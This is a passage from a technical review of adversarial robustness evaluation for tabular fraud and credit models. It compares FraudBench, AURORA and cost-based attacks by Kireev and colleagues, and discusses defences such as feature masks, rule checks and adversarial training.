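A mask takes options away from the attacker, so it is surprising that it raised the number of successes on Lending Club. The explanation starts with how many predictions changed, whether or not the records obeyed the rules. *FraudBench* reports what share of those changes were rule-compliant, so dividing the successes by that share gives the total:

| Dataset and protocol | Predictions changed | Share that obeyed the rules | Successes |
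|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, repair | About 2,829 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| Lending Club, repair and mask | About 2,832 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, repair | About 198 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS, repair and mask | About 4 | 100% | 4.3 |

On Lending Club, the mask hardly affected how many predictions changed, but it made all of the altered records comply with the rules. This is probably because the mask protects fields whose rules the attack doesn't repair, though the study does not test this. Without the mask, the attack can recalculate the instalment and still raise open accounts above total accounts. Both of these counts come from the credit bureau, so a mask for borrowers freezes them and the attack can't break the rule that relates them.

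On IEEE-CIS, the share of rule-compliant changes also rose, from 47.4% to 100%, but there the mask removed nearly all of the attack's ability to change predictions. *FraudBench* attributes the contrast to the overlap between the fields an attacker can alter and the fields the model relies on. Borrowers supply several of the facts that predict default, while much of the evidence of payment fraud is in fields that the payment company computes.

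If the software leaves one-hot columns on their usual scale from 0 to 1, the budget also keeps an attack from moving any of them by more than 0.1. The attack could turn [1, 0, 0] into [0.9, 0.1, 0.1], but the repair would turn that back into [1, 0, 0]. In that case, the repaired attack could never switch a category, so its successes on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov must have come from numeric fields.

This would explain why the repair alone helped the Sparkov model so much. The data have only 11 original fields but 75 columns after encoding, so most of the columns must represent categories. Without repair, the attack could add small fractions to dozens of them, and the score fell to 0.005. Repair removed those fractions, and the score recovered to 0.440. On IEEE-CIS, repair did not produce a similar recovery, probably because changes to numeric fields caused most of the damage. The score there rose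 only when the mask froze those fields.

The Lending Club figure of 2,832.3 may be too high for a related reason. The study mentions a rule for valid categories only for the loan's term. If the software didn't check other categories, such as the loan's purpose, a record with a value of 0.1 for a second purpose would count as valid. The attack could then put small fractions in every such column that the mask lets it change. A stricter check might lower the figure, but the increase from 3.7 is so large that the case against filtering would probably still hold.

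### Changed rankings and other limits

*FraudBench* then asks whether the protocol affects which model a bank would choose. It compares the neural network with XGBoost and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of three models. CAPGD can't attack XGBoost, which has no gradient, so this comparison uses Square Attack, a black-box attack based on random search. In each cell, the first score is for the attack without rules and the second is after filtering:

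| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.121, 0.305 | 0.179, 0.360 | 0.139, 0.367 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109, 0.432 | 0.037, 0.548 | 0.063, 0.516 |
| Sparkov | 0.003, 0.625 | 0.109, 0.678 | 0.074, 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the order reverses completely, with the neural network first without rules and last after filtering. On Lending Club, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost by a small margin. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first and the other two swap places.

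If filtering mostly restores the original records, the second score in each pair is close to the model's ordinary accuracy, and these reversals add little to TabularBench's finding that the most accurate model need not be the most robust. A bank would want to know how the models rank under repairs and a mask, but the study did not run Square Attack that way.

The ranking also depends on the attack. On the anonymous card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack, the best of the three models, but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump searches for a small change but normally has no fixed budget, so it may have altered the records more than Square Attack did. Still, a model that holds up well under one attack is hardly a safe choice if another defeats it. Because of the computing time, the study ran HopSkipJump only on XGBoost, with fewer than three runs on some datasets.

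Some results are also unstable because fraud is rare. The test set of anonymous card payments contains only about ten frauds, and the neural network's score on unaltered data had a standard deviation of 0.189 across runs. According to the study, three runs may be too few. The study didn't test CAA or MOEVA, either of which might find attacks that CAPGD missed. It also gives every numeric field the same budget in standard deviations, regardless of how much effort a change would take.

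### Counting implausible records for less

AURORA, the testing tool from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, takes the remaining approach. It keeps every altered record but reduces the weight of those beyond its distance threshold, T = 2C + Σ |median(Xⱼ)|, where C is the number of categorical fields and the sum covers the numeric ones. If x is the distance beyond T, the weight is

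1 − 0.9x/T for x up to T, and T / (20(x − T/2)) after that.

The case study is a model that detects network intrusions from two categorical and two numeric fields. Without validity rules, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions. The altered records lay about 147 units from the originals, against a threshold of 4.03, so the figure adjusted for distance was only 0.12%. A second version of the attack rounded values that had to be whole numbers and restored valid categories at the end. It changed 42.9% of the predictions, and the adjustment did not reduce that figure.

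The typical distance in that version was 4 because both categories were switched, and the 2C term was large enough that such records passed at full weight.

AURORA applies an extra penalty for malformed categories, but only to records that are already beyond the distance threshold of 4.03. If an attack changes one field from [1, 0, 0] to [0.9, 0.1, 0], two columns differ, so the distance is 2. The record is below the threshold and counts in full, even though it can't exist.

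The numeric part of the threshold has a deeper problem, because a median shows where a field's typical value lies in relation to zero. Plausibility depends on how much values vary and which ones occur together. To see the effect, take records with only two fields, age and income, with these invented statistics:

| | Range | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 78 | 39 | 41 | 12 |
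| Income | $0 to $200,000 | $60,000 | $66,000 | $40,000 |

Suppose an attack raises one applicant's income from $48,000 to $148,000. The weight of this record depends on how the tester has scaled the fields:

| Scaling | Threshold | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields run from 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original units | 60,039 | 100,000 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0.008 |

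Every row has the same applicant and the same lie, so the plausibility measure should be the same for each. AURORA scales its numeric fields before measuring distance, but the result then depends on how they are scaled. Even with both fields running from 0 to 1, replacing age with year of birth changes that field's median from 0.35 to 0.65. The largest income change that counts in full would then rise from $130,000 to $190,000, although the record contains the same information.

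The discount also affects the final result in the same way as a filter. AURORA combines its measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The intrusion model scored an average of 65 against the attacks suited to tables, and 13 against the most effective of them. Against the attacks that ignored the rules, it averaged 83 and scored 73 against the most effective, because most of their successes had lost nearly all their weight. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* warns that a user could mistake the higher scores for real robustness. A low weight shows that an attack produced invalid records, but the tester needs an attack that searches for valid ones to find out whether they exist.

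## What it costs to change a value

Distance measures, including AURORA's, don't account for how hard a change is to make. A $100,000 increase in income is the same distance whether the applicant found a better job or typed a different number. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace distance with the amount an attacker would have to spend.

### Whether it matters that anyone notices

Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether a change to $201 is perceptible or, if not, what amount would be. The usual distance measures are no use for judging a switch from Android to an iPhone. Kireev and colleagues also doubt that perceptibility matters. A thief who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector has made an obvious change, but is better off than one who stopped at $201. Whether or not the switch to an iPhone is perceptible, posing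 as an iPhone user costs the thief something, and that cost affects whether the attack is worth trying.

Simonetto and colleagues reply that imperceptibility still matters wherever staff check records by hand, because the staff may stop an attack that has misled the model. The Luxembourg bank study they cite is not the best support for this, because staff there re-examined only rejected requests and so never saw a record that misled the model into approving it. Their argument is stronger for a lender whose loan officers read every application before paying out.

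Kireev and colleagues have an answer to this. An attacker can subtract the expected loss from detection from the gain. If q is the probability that a checker catches the altered record, the expected profit is

(1 − q) × gain − cost.

Suppose an attacker can disguise a $200 payment in two ways:

| Disguise | Cost | Chance of detection | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | $0.30 | 40% | $119.70 |
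| Subtle | $20.30 | 10% | $159.70 |

Here the attacker does better by paying an extra $20 for a change that fewer people notice, so imperceptibility is worth money. But this result depends on having a separate q for each disguise. Kireev and colleagues suggest estimating the risk from public statistics, which would usually give one average rate for a whole type of fraud. If q is 25% in both rows, the crude disguise earns $149.70 and the subtle one $129.70. An average rate makes all attacks less attractive but gives the attacker no reason to prefer a subtle change to an obvious one.

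The formula therefore reconciles the two views only in principle. Finding q for a particular record means predicting whether a checker would query it. This is the problem of measuring perceptibility again, and nobody has tested the existing measures against human judgement. The experiments by Kireev and colleagues leave q out, which is reasonable when the model's decision is final, as it was for the six altered payments that a commercial fraud system accepted without review. Omitting q is much less reasonable when a loan officer reads the form, especially if detection could lead to prosecution as well as a lost loan.

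### Costs, gains and budgets

The cost of turning record x into x′ is a sum over the fields:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ).

Each field has its own cost of change, and leaving a field unchanged costs nothing. Costs can be assigned to changes in categories as well as numbers, and increasing a value may cost more or less than decreasing it. For example, a borrower must pay $500 to lower a credit-card balance by that amount, but can raise it by $500 with a single purchase.

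A cost-bounded attacker looks for a record x′ that misleads the model and satisfies c(x, x′) ≤ ε. This is the usual attack with a perturbation budget, except that ε is in dollars.

The same budget for every record is unrealistic, though, because nobody would spend $30 to get a $20 payment accepted. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the gain, g, as what the attacker receives if the attack succeeds, and the utility as the gain minus the cost:

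u = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the alterations don't affect the gain, each record has its own budget of g(x) − τ. An attacker who wants at least $50 from each fraud can spend up to $10 on disguising a $60 payment and up to $450 on a $500 one.

Changing an immutable feature has an infinite cost, as does decreasing a field that can only increase, so no budget covers either change. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already described the extreme case, in which every change from one record to another either costs one unit or is impossible. A feature mask does much the same by marking each feature as changeable or fixed, but costs can also represent the doubtful cases in between. If moving house costs $5,000, few people would do it to get a $10,000 loan, but some might for a loan of $1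 million.

Most of the framework comes from that 2004 paper, which treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each altered feature has a cost, and the adversary attacks only if the lowest total cost of evading the classifier is less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Finding the lowest-cost set of changes is then a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items of different weights and values.

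There is also a quick test for whether any attack is worthwhile. Suppose a message's spam score has to fall by 3 points, and the most efficient change available lowers it by 0.25 points per dollar. The attack must then cost at least $12, so a spammer who would gain $10 has no reason to try. For a model of this kind, the calculation proves that no profitable attack exists, whereas a search that finds none may have missed one.

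Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied attackers who must find out how the classifier behaves. Their cost function is a weighted ℓ1 distance, in which each feature's weight is the cost of changing it by one unit. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely replaced costs with mathematical distances after the discovery of adversarial examples for image models.

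### Buying the best change first

Kireev and colleagues search for an attack by changing one field at a time. From the current record, the algorithm considers every permitted record that differs in a single field and is within the budget. It then picks the one with the highest value of

(new score − old score) / cost of the change,

where the score is the model's estimate for the label the attacker wants. It repeats this until the score passes 0.5. For numeric fields it tries only values on a grid, so it may miss a cheaper value between two grid points.

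Suppose a record scores 0.35, and two changes are available. One adds 0.05 for $1, and the other adds 0.20 for $10, or 0.02 per dollar. The search makes the $1 change first because it adds more per dollar, but the score only reaches 0.40, which is not enough. It then makes the $10 change and reaches 0.60, having spent $11. The $10 change alone would have been enough, raising the score to 0.55. With a budget of exactly $10, the search would have failed, because the first change would have left only $9.

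Such mistakes were uncommon in the experiments. The team compared the greedy search with uniform-cost search, which examines records in order of cost, so it always finds the cheapest attack. The median greedy attack cost the same as the cheapest one. On average, greedy attacks cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest across all the models, and 1.03 times as much for the neural network TabNet. In a few cases they cost over 100 times as much. On the team's payment data, where changes cost $0.10, $0.20 or $20, a ratio that high means the greedy attack included the $20 change when one costing 20 cents or less would have worked.

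The search needs no gradient, so it also works on tree models, but it needs the model's score for every record it tries. Kireev and colleagues say that such attacks require thousands of these queries, but their cost function leaves out the cost of making them. A fraudster who had to submit thousands of real payments would run up costs, and probably attract attention, long before finding the 30-cent disguise. The calculated costs are more realistic for someone who can search on a surrogate model, although the disguise might then fail against the real model.

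### What small budgets achieved

The team tested three datasets. TwitterBot has more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of which belong to bots. IEEE-CIS has about 600,000 online payments, and the attacker could change three fields: the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. Home Credit has about 300,000 loan applications. The table shows success rates on the first two, averaged over a logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet:

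| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Cost no higher than the gain | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

The $10 budget for IEEE-CIS is too small to buy a new card, so the attacks changed only the device, the email domain or both, for 30 cents at most. A $1 budget would have allowed the same changes.

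The last figure in that row, 68.2%, is probably an error. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a $30 budget already permits all of them, and removing the limit should make no difference. When the team kept 10 candidate records at each step instead of one, success was 56.0% with or without the limit, and with 100 records it was 56.5% either way.

Nearly every attack on TabNet worked. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, although that model was only 62% accurate before the attacks. In *FraudBench*, the mask stopped almost all attacks on the same dataset, but the attack used there probably could not switch categories. The three fields that Kireev and colleagues left open are all categorical, and their search can switch categories.

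The average profit on IEEE-CIS ranged from about $10 to about $125 per attack, depending on the model. No attack could cost more than $20.30, so the profit depends mostly on the size of the payments. The $125 average was for TabNet, so the average payment there must have been between about $125 and $145.

On Home Credit, the published charts show success rates of roughly 80% or more for budgets from $1 to $10,000. The attacks cost around $20 or less on average, even when the budget was far larger. Both models were weak, with accuracies of 65% and 68% where guessing would score 50%. Many records may lie close to a weak model's decision boundary, where a cheap change is enough to alter the prediction.

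The team also compared its greedy search with a version of PGD that used the same prices as weights, an approach similar to the measure by Ballet and colleagues. The greedy search succeeded more often and at lower cost against TabNet, the only model tested in this comparison. IEEE-CIS is a hard test for a gradient method because all the fields that can be changed are categorical, but the team reports equivalent results on TwitterBot, whose fields are numeric.

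In a later, less favourable comparison, Simonetto and colleagues tested BF*, a related graph search, on four datasets with an ℓ2 budget instead of prices. On Lending Club loans, BF* lowered the accuracy of the network RLN from 68.3% to 38.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 0.2%. CAA was up to 418 times faster than BF*. BF* did better than CAPGD on botnet traffic, where it lowered TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0% and CAPGD did not lower it at all. The test provides little evidence about attacks with real prices, and BF* cannot handle rules between fields. The results suggest that searching one field at a time works better on a table with three changeable categorical fields than on one with dozens of linked numeric fields.

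### Where the prices came from

Kireev and colleagues describe their prices as based on hypothetical scenarios. They took some from illegal online markets, such as the $20 for a payment card, and chose others for the sake of an example. These are the main ones for Home Credit:

| Field | Price of a change |
|---|---|
| Weekday or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Car ownership, housing type, occupation | $100 |
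| Education, family status, having children | $1,000 |
| Income | $1 for each extra dollar |
| Credit score from an outside agency | $10,000 for each halving of the gap to the maximum |

The last price, for raising a credit score, isn't proportional to the size of the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. An ordinary distance measure would treat the first change as five times as large. The team based the price on a practice in which people pay to share the credit account of someone with a better history, but doesn't know how the agencies calculate their scores.

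The income price is harder to defend. If the lender never checks income, a dishonest applicant can add $10,000 to the form at no cost. If the lender does check, the applicant needs convincing evidence, and its price doesn't necessarily rise by a dollar for every dollar claimed. The $1,000 price for changing family status has the same problem, because an unverified answer may cost far less and a real divorce far more.

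Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on each cost, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But the safe lower bound for an unverified field is close to zero. Someone who set cautious costs for a loan application would end up with many fields that are free to change and others that are impossible to change, which is nearly a mask again. Costs are most useful for the fields in between, such as those that require a new card or a supporting document.

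Adding up prices also assumes that the fields are independent. The team tried to avoid linked fields, but its list includes three that each record whether two of an applicant's addresses (registered, home and work) are in different regions. If the registered address is in the same region as both the home and the workplace, those two must also be in the same region. The search could create a contradiction by changing only one of the three fields. The total may then be too low, because it leaves out the further changes needed to keep the record consistent. It may also be too high in other cases, because one move can change two of these fields, which are priced at $100 each.

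### What the attacker gains

The gains are more doubtful than the costs. For TwitterBot, the team measured the gain as the number of followers and subtracted a cost in dollars, which treats each follower as worth $1. The success rate fell from 87.0% to 21.6% when the cost could not exceed the gain, but the 21.6% would change if a follower were worth ten cents or ten dollars.

For Home Credit, the gain is the full loan amount, which is why the average utility reached $400,000 to $600,000. But borrowers have to repay loans, so the full amount is profit only for someone who never pays anything back. With the invented applicant's $10,000 loan, a borrower who makes six payments of $332.14 and then stops paying keeps about $8,007. A borrower who repays in full saves about $2,167 in interest if the only alternative was a loan at 2% a month instead of 1%.

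Kireev and colleagues also give the loan amounts in dollars without discussing the currency of the data, although Home Credit has lent mainly outside the United States. If the amounts are in another currency, subtracting dollar costs from them makes no sense.

These errors affect the profits much more than the success rates. When an attack costs around $20, getting the loan would be worthwhile even if the true gain were a hundredth of the stated one.

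The published average profits also don't match the team's definition of average utility, which covers successful attacks only. When the attacker on Home Credit required a profit of at least $800,000, every success must have brought in at least that much, yet the published averages for attacks with a required profit are between $200,000 and $400,000. The team probably averaged over all the attacked records and counted failures as zero. The $125 for TabNet would be about the same under either method, since nearly all of those attacks succeeded, but the $10 at the bottom of the range may reflect many failures.

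The main experiments assume that altering a record doesn't change the gain. This rules out a thief who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000. It also rules out fraudsters who learn that a huge payment is likely to be caught and make smaller ones more often, an example from *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the game that Dalvi and colleagues introduced.

Kireev and colleagues ran one test in which the attacker could change the payment amount, and found little difference in the profits from undefended models. That result was likely from the start, because a larger payment added nothing to the profit. Each extra $1 brought in $1 but was also counted as costing the attacker $1, even though someone spending another person's money doesn't bear that cost.

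The team acknowledges that a defender has to estimate the attacker's aims, costs, budget and gains, and that the effects of wrong estimates need more study. Errors matter most when the defender uses the estimates to build the model, as in training against cost-aware attacks.

### Prices or distances

Ben-Tov and colleagues object that someone has to set monetary costs by hand for each new subject area. Their attack, CaFA, instead derives its costs from the data and uses the size and number of changes as a proxy for effort and expense.

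The two approaches can rank the same changes very differently. This table uses the Home Credit prices and assumes that income ranges from $0 to $200,000:

| Change | Price | Fields altered | Largest numeric change, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | $0.10 | 1 | None |
| Weekday, email flag and type of loan | $0.30 | 3 | None |
| Education | $1,000 | 1 | None |
| Income up by $4,000 | $4,000 | 1 | 2% |

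The 30-cent change is the hardest of the four if difficulty is measured by the number of fields changed. CaFA also can't distinguish a change of weekday from a change of education, although one costs 10,000 times as much as the other.

The proxy worked better when Ben-Tov and colleagues edited real phishing pages by hand. CaFA kept numeric changes small, so the web addresses needed only minor edits, whereas a drastic change might have required buying a new domain. Altering few fields also helped, because editing only the links on a page was easier than changing several parts that depended on each other. All the fields described one web page, and one person could edit them with the same tools. In a loan application, the applicant can simply type some fields, but others need a document or another person's help, so the number of fields changed is a much poorer guide to effort.

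Data-derived costs are still useful for comparing attacks across many public datasets, where nobody knows the true costs. A lender testing its own model can do better by sorting changes, even roughly, into free, cheap, expensive and impossible.

### When applicants respond to the model

Costs have a similar role in strategic classification, which studies people who adapt to a model's rules. *Strategic Classification* (Moritz Hardt and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant, who knows the classifier and the cost of every change, alters the records to get the greatest net benefit. The Jury tries to choose a classifier that will still give the right answers after those changes.

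Kireev and colleagues note that such people aren't considered adversaries in this literature, and that their gain is usually just the classifier's decision, +1 or −1. Moving from rejection to approval is then worth 2 to every applicant, whether the loan is for $1,000 or $1 million.

Suppose that applicants with at least 60 points are good risks, and that each extra point costs an applicant 0.1. Approval is worth 2, so applicants will add at most 20 points to get it. If the lender sets the bar at 60, everyone who starts with at least 40 can reach it. If the lender sets it at 80, only those who start with at least 60 can, so the lender approves all the good risks and no one else.

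With many fields and arbitrary costs, there may be no such simple answer. Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best possible classifier is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist, but that an efficient method does exist for one natural class of cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) returns to the problem and defines a local optimum as a more modest goal.

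Even the simple solution harms honest applicants. Those who start with between 60 and 80 points were already good risks, but they must now pay to reach a threshold that the lender raised to keep others out. Any who don't know about the higher threshold, or can't afford to reach it, will be refused a loan that they would have repaid.

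## How defenders use masks, rules and costs

A lender can try to make false entries useless instead of raising the threshold for everyone. The simplest way is to reject records that cannot be true.

### Rejecting records that break rules

Before a record reaches the model, software checks it against a list of rules and rejects it if, for example, it lists a loan of $9,500 with the instalment for $10,000. This check takes little computation and stops most attacks that ignore the rules. In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that every botnet record altered by PGD broke the rules, while every one altered by FENCE, which adjusts linked fields together, obeyed them.

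The software can't reject an altered record that obeys the rules. The same team tested a rough equivalent for text, a proofreading service that corrects spelling. It eliminated 87.4% of the successful attacks that replaced letters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", but only 7.3% of those that swapped words for synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy".

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* reports that keeping the values valid added little to the running time of its black-box attacks. Instead of checking the recorded instalment, a lender could ignore it and calculate its own. This would prevent contradictions, but it would also make the attack easier, because an applicant who asked for a smaller loan would automatically get the matching instalment.

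### Leaving out the fields an attacker can change

A lender worried about false incomes can train a model that doesn't use income. Kireev and colleagues excluded every alterable field by setting them all to zero in training and testing. The table shows the resulting accuracy. Its last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the full model's advantage over guessing that remained.

| Dataset | Guessing | All fields | Without alterable fields | Advantage kept |
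|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 0.566 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 99% |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.500 | 0.755 | 0.685 | 73% |
| Home Credit | 0.501 | 0.680 | 0.556 | 31% |

On TwitterBot, removing fields to protect the model barely reduced its performance, so the team tested no other defence there. On Home Credit, only five of the 33 fields were left, and the model did barely better than chance. But the number of fields removed doesn't reliably predict the loss in performance. On IEEE-CIS, the team removed just three fields, and the model lost more than a quarter of its advantage over chance.

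If the mask is right, no attack can succeed, because the model never receives an altered value. No other defence in these experiments offers this guarantee. But if the mask wrongly treats a field as safe, the guarantee fails, and the damage may be worse than before because a model with five fields relies more on each one than a model with 33. An attacker who can alter one of the five may therefore gain more influence over the result.

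Leaving out every field that applicants can change can also give those who are rejected no way to earn approval. Ustun and colleagues found this problem with permanent marks for past default.

### Training on altered records

Adversarial training keeps the alterable fields but makes the model less sensitive to changes in them. In each round, the defender attacks the current model and then adjusts it to label the altered records correctly. Kireev and colleagues write the goal as

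min over θ of the average of [ max error(θ; x′, y), with c(x, x′) ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x′ for the altered record and c for the attacker's cost. The inner part finds the most damaging record the attacker can afford, and the outer part finds the parameters that limit the damage.

Their own greedy search is too slow for the inner part of training, because it can take seconds per record and training needs thousands of altered records. PGD is much faster, but its projection step is hard when the records within the cost limit are scattered points, as they are with categorical features. The team therefore replaced those records with a larger, simpler set that has no gaps.

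For a categorical field, the simplified cost is

(price of the cheapest switch) × ½‖x − x′‖₁,

with the categories in one-hot form. Suppose it costs $100 to switch from renting to owning and $300 to switch from renting to a mortgage. Either switch changes two columns by 1, so the distance is 2 and the simplified cost is $100. A $30 budget buys three tenths of a switch, [0.7, 0.3, 0]. Numeric fields have a price per unit, which can differ between increases and decreases. The total is then a weighted ℓ1 distance, and the affordable records form a weighted ℓ1 ball, the set of all points within a given distance of the original. Fast methods for projecting onto such a ball already existed.

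The defender can also handle some prices that are not proportional to the change by first rescaling the field. For example, if the credit-score field in Home Credit stores the number of times the gap to the maximum score has halved, each halving costs a flat $10,000.

The simplified cost never exceeds the real one, so the ball contains every record the attacker could afford. A model that resisted everything in the ball would resist every real attack within the budget, but PGD doesn't test every point, so the training doesn't guarantee this. The ball also contains many impossible records, and defending against them can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. The printed formula doesn't keep one-hot columns between 0 and 1, so a $10 budget would allow a change to the 10-cent device field a hundred times as large as a real switch.

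### Guessing the attacker's budget and goal

A defender can train against an attacker who has the same budget ε for every record, or against a profit-seeking attacker whose budget for each record is g(x) − τ, the gain from the attack minus the smallest profit the attacker would accept. If the gain is the loan amount and τ is $500,000, training protects a $600,000 loan against up to $100,000 of spending but does not protect a $400,000 loan. Lowering τ extends protection to smaller loans and to higher spending on each loan.

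Training with a fixed budget worked when the defender guessed the attacker's budget correctly. Attackers who also had a fixed budget profited only by spending more than the defender had assumed. But an attacker with $1,000 still made a high profit against a model trained for a $10 budget.

Training against profit-seeking attackers also made models more robust to them. On IEEE-CIS, these attackers succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the defender had assumed. On Home Credit, training with τ at $1 million cut their success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. That training gave attackers a budget only for loans above $1 million, so it probably made the model less sensitive to changes in smaller applications too.

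The two kinds of training differed most when the defender misjudged the attacker's goal. Training against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against profit-seekers on Home Credit, and the model trained with a $4,000 budget sometimes let them profit more than an undefended model did. Such training protects every loan equally, while profit-seekers care most about the few large ones. Training against profit-seekers also helped against fixed-budget attackers on both datasets. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it when the attacker's goal is unknown, although the gains behind this advice are overstated on Home Credit.

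Fixed-budget training helped against profit-seeking attackers on IEEE-CIS, but training with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that dropping the three alterable fields was better. This is because changing all three fields costs $20.30, so a model that resists every $30 attack must give the same answer whatever those fields contain. It can therefore do no better than a model trained without them.

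### Adversarial training, clipping and ensembles

*FraudBench* compares three possible defences by the area under the precision–recall curve. The attack used repairs and a mask on the three datasets with rules, but used neither on the anonymous card payments.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
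| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymous card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on all three datasets with rules. The Lending Club result is surprisingly good, since the undefended network scored only 0.308 on unaltered loans. The extra training may also have improved the model's ordinary ranking. But the defender trained the network on records from CAPGD, the same attack the test used. A genetic search has succeeded on other models where CAPGD failed, and *FraudBench* leaves that comparison to future work.

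*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* reports that small changes made with FGSM reduced a credit model's area under the ROC curve from 0.735 to 0.658, and that attacks raised the expected loss on the loan portfolio by about 5%. Adversarial training reversed much of the damage.

The clipping defence in *FraudBench* pulls any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It had little chance of working because the attack moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. An income one standard deviation above average could rise only to 1.1, far below the limit. But clipping does change genuine extreme values, such as unusually large payments, which may be useful signs of fraud. That could be why it made the IEEE-CIS and Sparkov results worse. Unlike a rule check, clipping also doesn't test whether fields agree with each other.

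The ensemble averages the predictions of a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030, slightly worse than ranking payments at random, which would score about 0.035 because 3.5% of them are fraudulent. It did well only on the anonymous payments, which include too few frauds for stable results. *FraudBench* uses the ensemble to compare types of model, not to defend the neural network.

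### Whether unrealistic examples protect against realistic attacks

Adversarial training would be cheaper if the altered records didn't have to be realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the difference. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a malware record, while AIMED, which modifies real program files and runs them to check that they still work, took 45 seconds. The team trained models on each kind of example and then subjected them to realistic attacks. The table shows the share of altered examples that each model still labelled correctly:

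| Task | No defence | Unrealistic training examples | Realistic training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, training on PGD examples protected the model completely, even though none of the examples satisfied the rules. It also reduced the model's ordinary performance less than training on FENCE examples did. On Virut, another botnet dataset, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD examples and to 0.72 with FENCE examples.

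On malware, training on examples from MoEvA2 gave no protection, with a score of 75.8%, even though the examples obeyed all the stated rules. Following the rules is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful training example. Using four times as many unrealistic examples made no real difference on the text or malware tasks.

According to the team, unrealistic examples help when they change records in the same direction as the realistic attack. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was at least 0.88 for botnets and text but only 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same field, the number of bytes sent through port 443.

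However, direction can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity was higher for tweets (0.92), where unrealistic examples gave only partial protection, than for the Neris botnet (0.88), where they gave complete protection. The team also found that the realistic text examples were more widely scattered, so the unrealistic ones may have missed many of them. The malware comparison is harder to interpret because PGD needs a gradient and the defended model was a random forest, which doesn't provide one. The team made the PGD examples on a separate neural network instead, and some may never have misled the forest.

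None of these tasks involved loans or patients. The closest evidence on loans comes from a 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues, who retrained a Lending Club network separately on equal numbers of rule-compliant examples from two attacks, MoEvA2 and the weaker C-PGD. Here, too, obeying the rules was not enough to make an example useful for retraining. C-PGD examples reduced MoEvA2's success rate from 97.5% to only 94.9%, while MoEvA2's own examples reduced it to 85.2%.

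### Adding rules on purpose

In the same 2021 study, the researchers tried to protect models by creating more rules. They took pairs of important, changeable fields and added a column for each pair. The column contains 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the average income is $66,000 and the average loan is $15,000. The invented applicant, with an income of $48,000 and a loan of $10,000, is below both, so the new column contains 0. If an attack raises the income to $70,000, the column has to become 1, or the record breaks the new rule. The column jumps between 0 and 1, so gradients don't help an attacker decide when to change it.

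These are MoEvA2's success rates against each defence:

| Model | No defence | Retraining | Added rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, neural network | 97.5% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| Lending Club, random forest | 41.5% | 3.9% | 19.7% | 0.8% |
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | Not tested |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Malware, random forest | 39.3% | 37.7% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
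| Phishing, random forest | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.0% | 15.9% |

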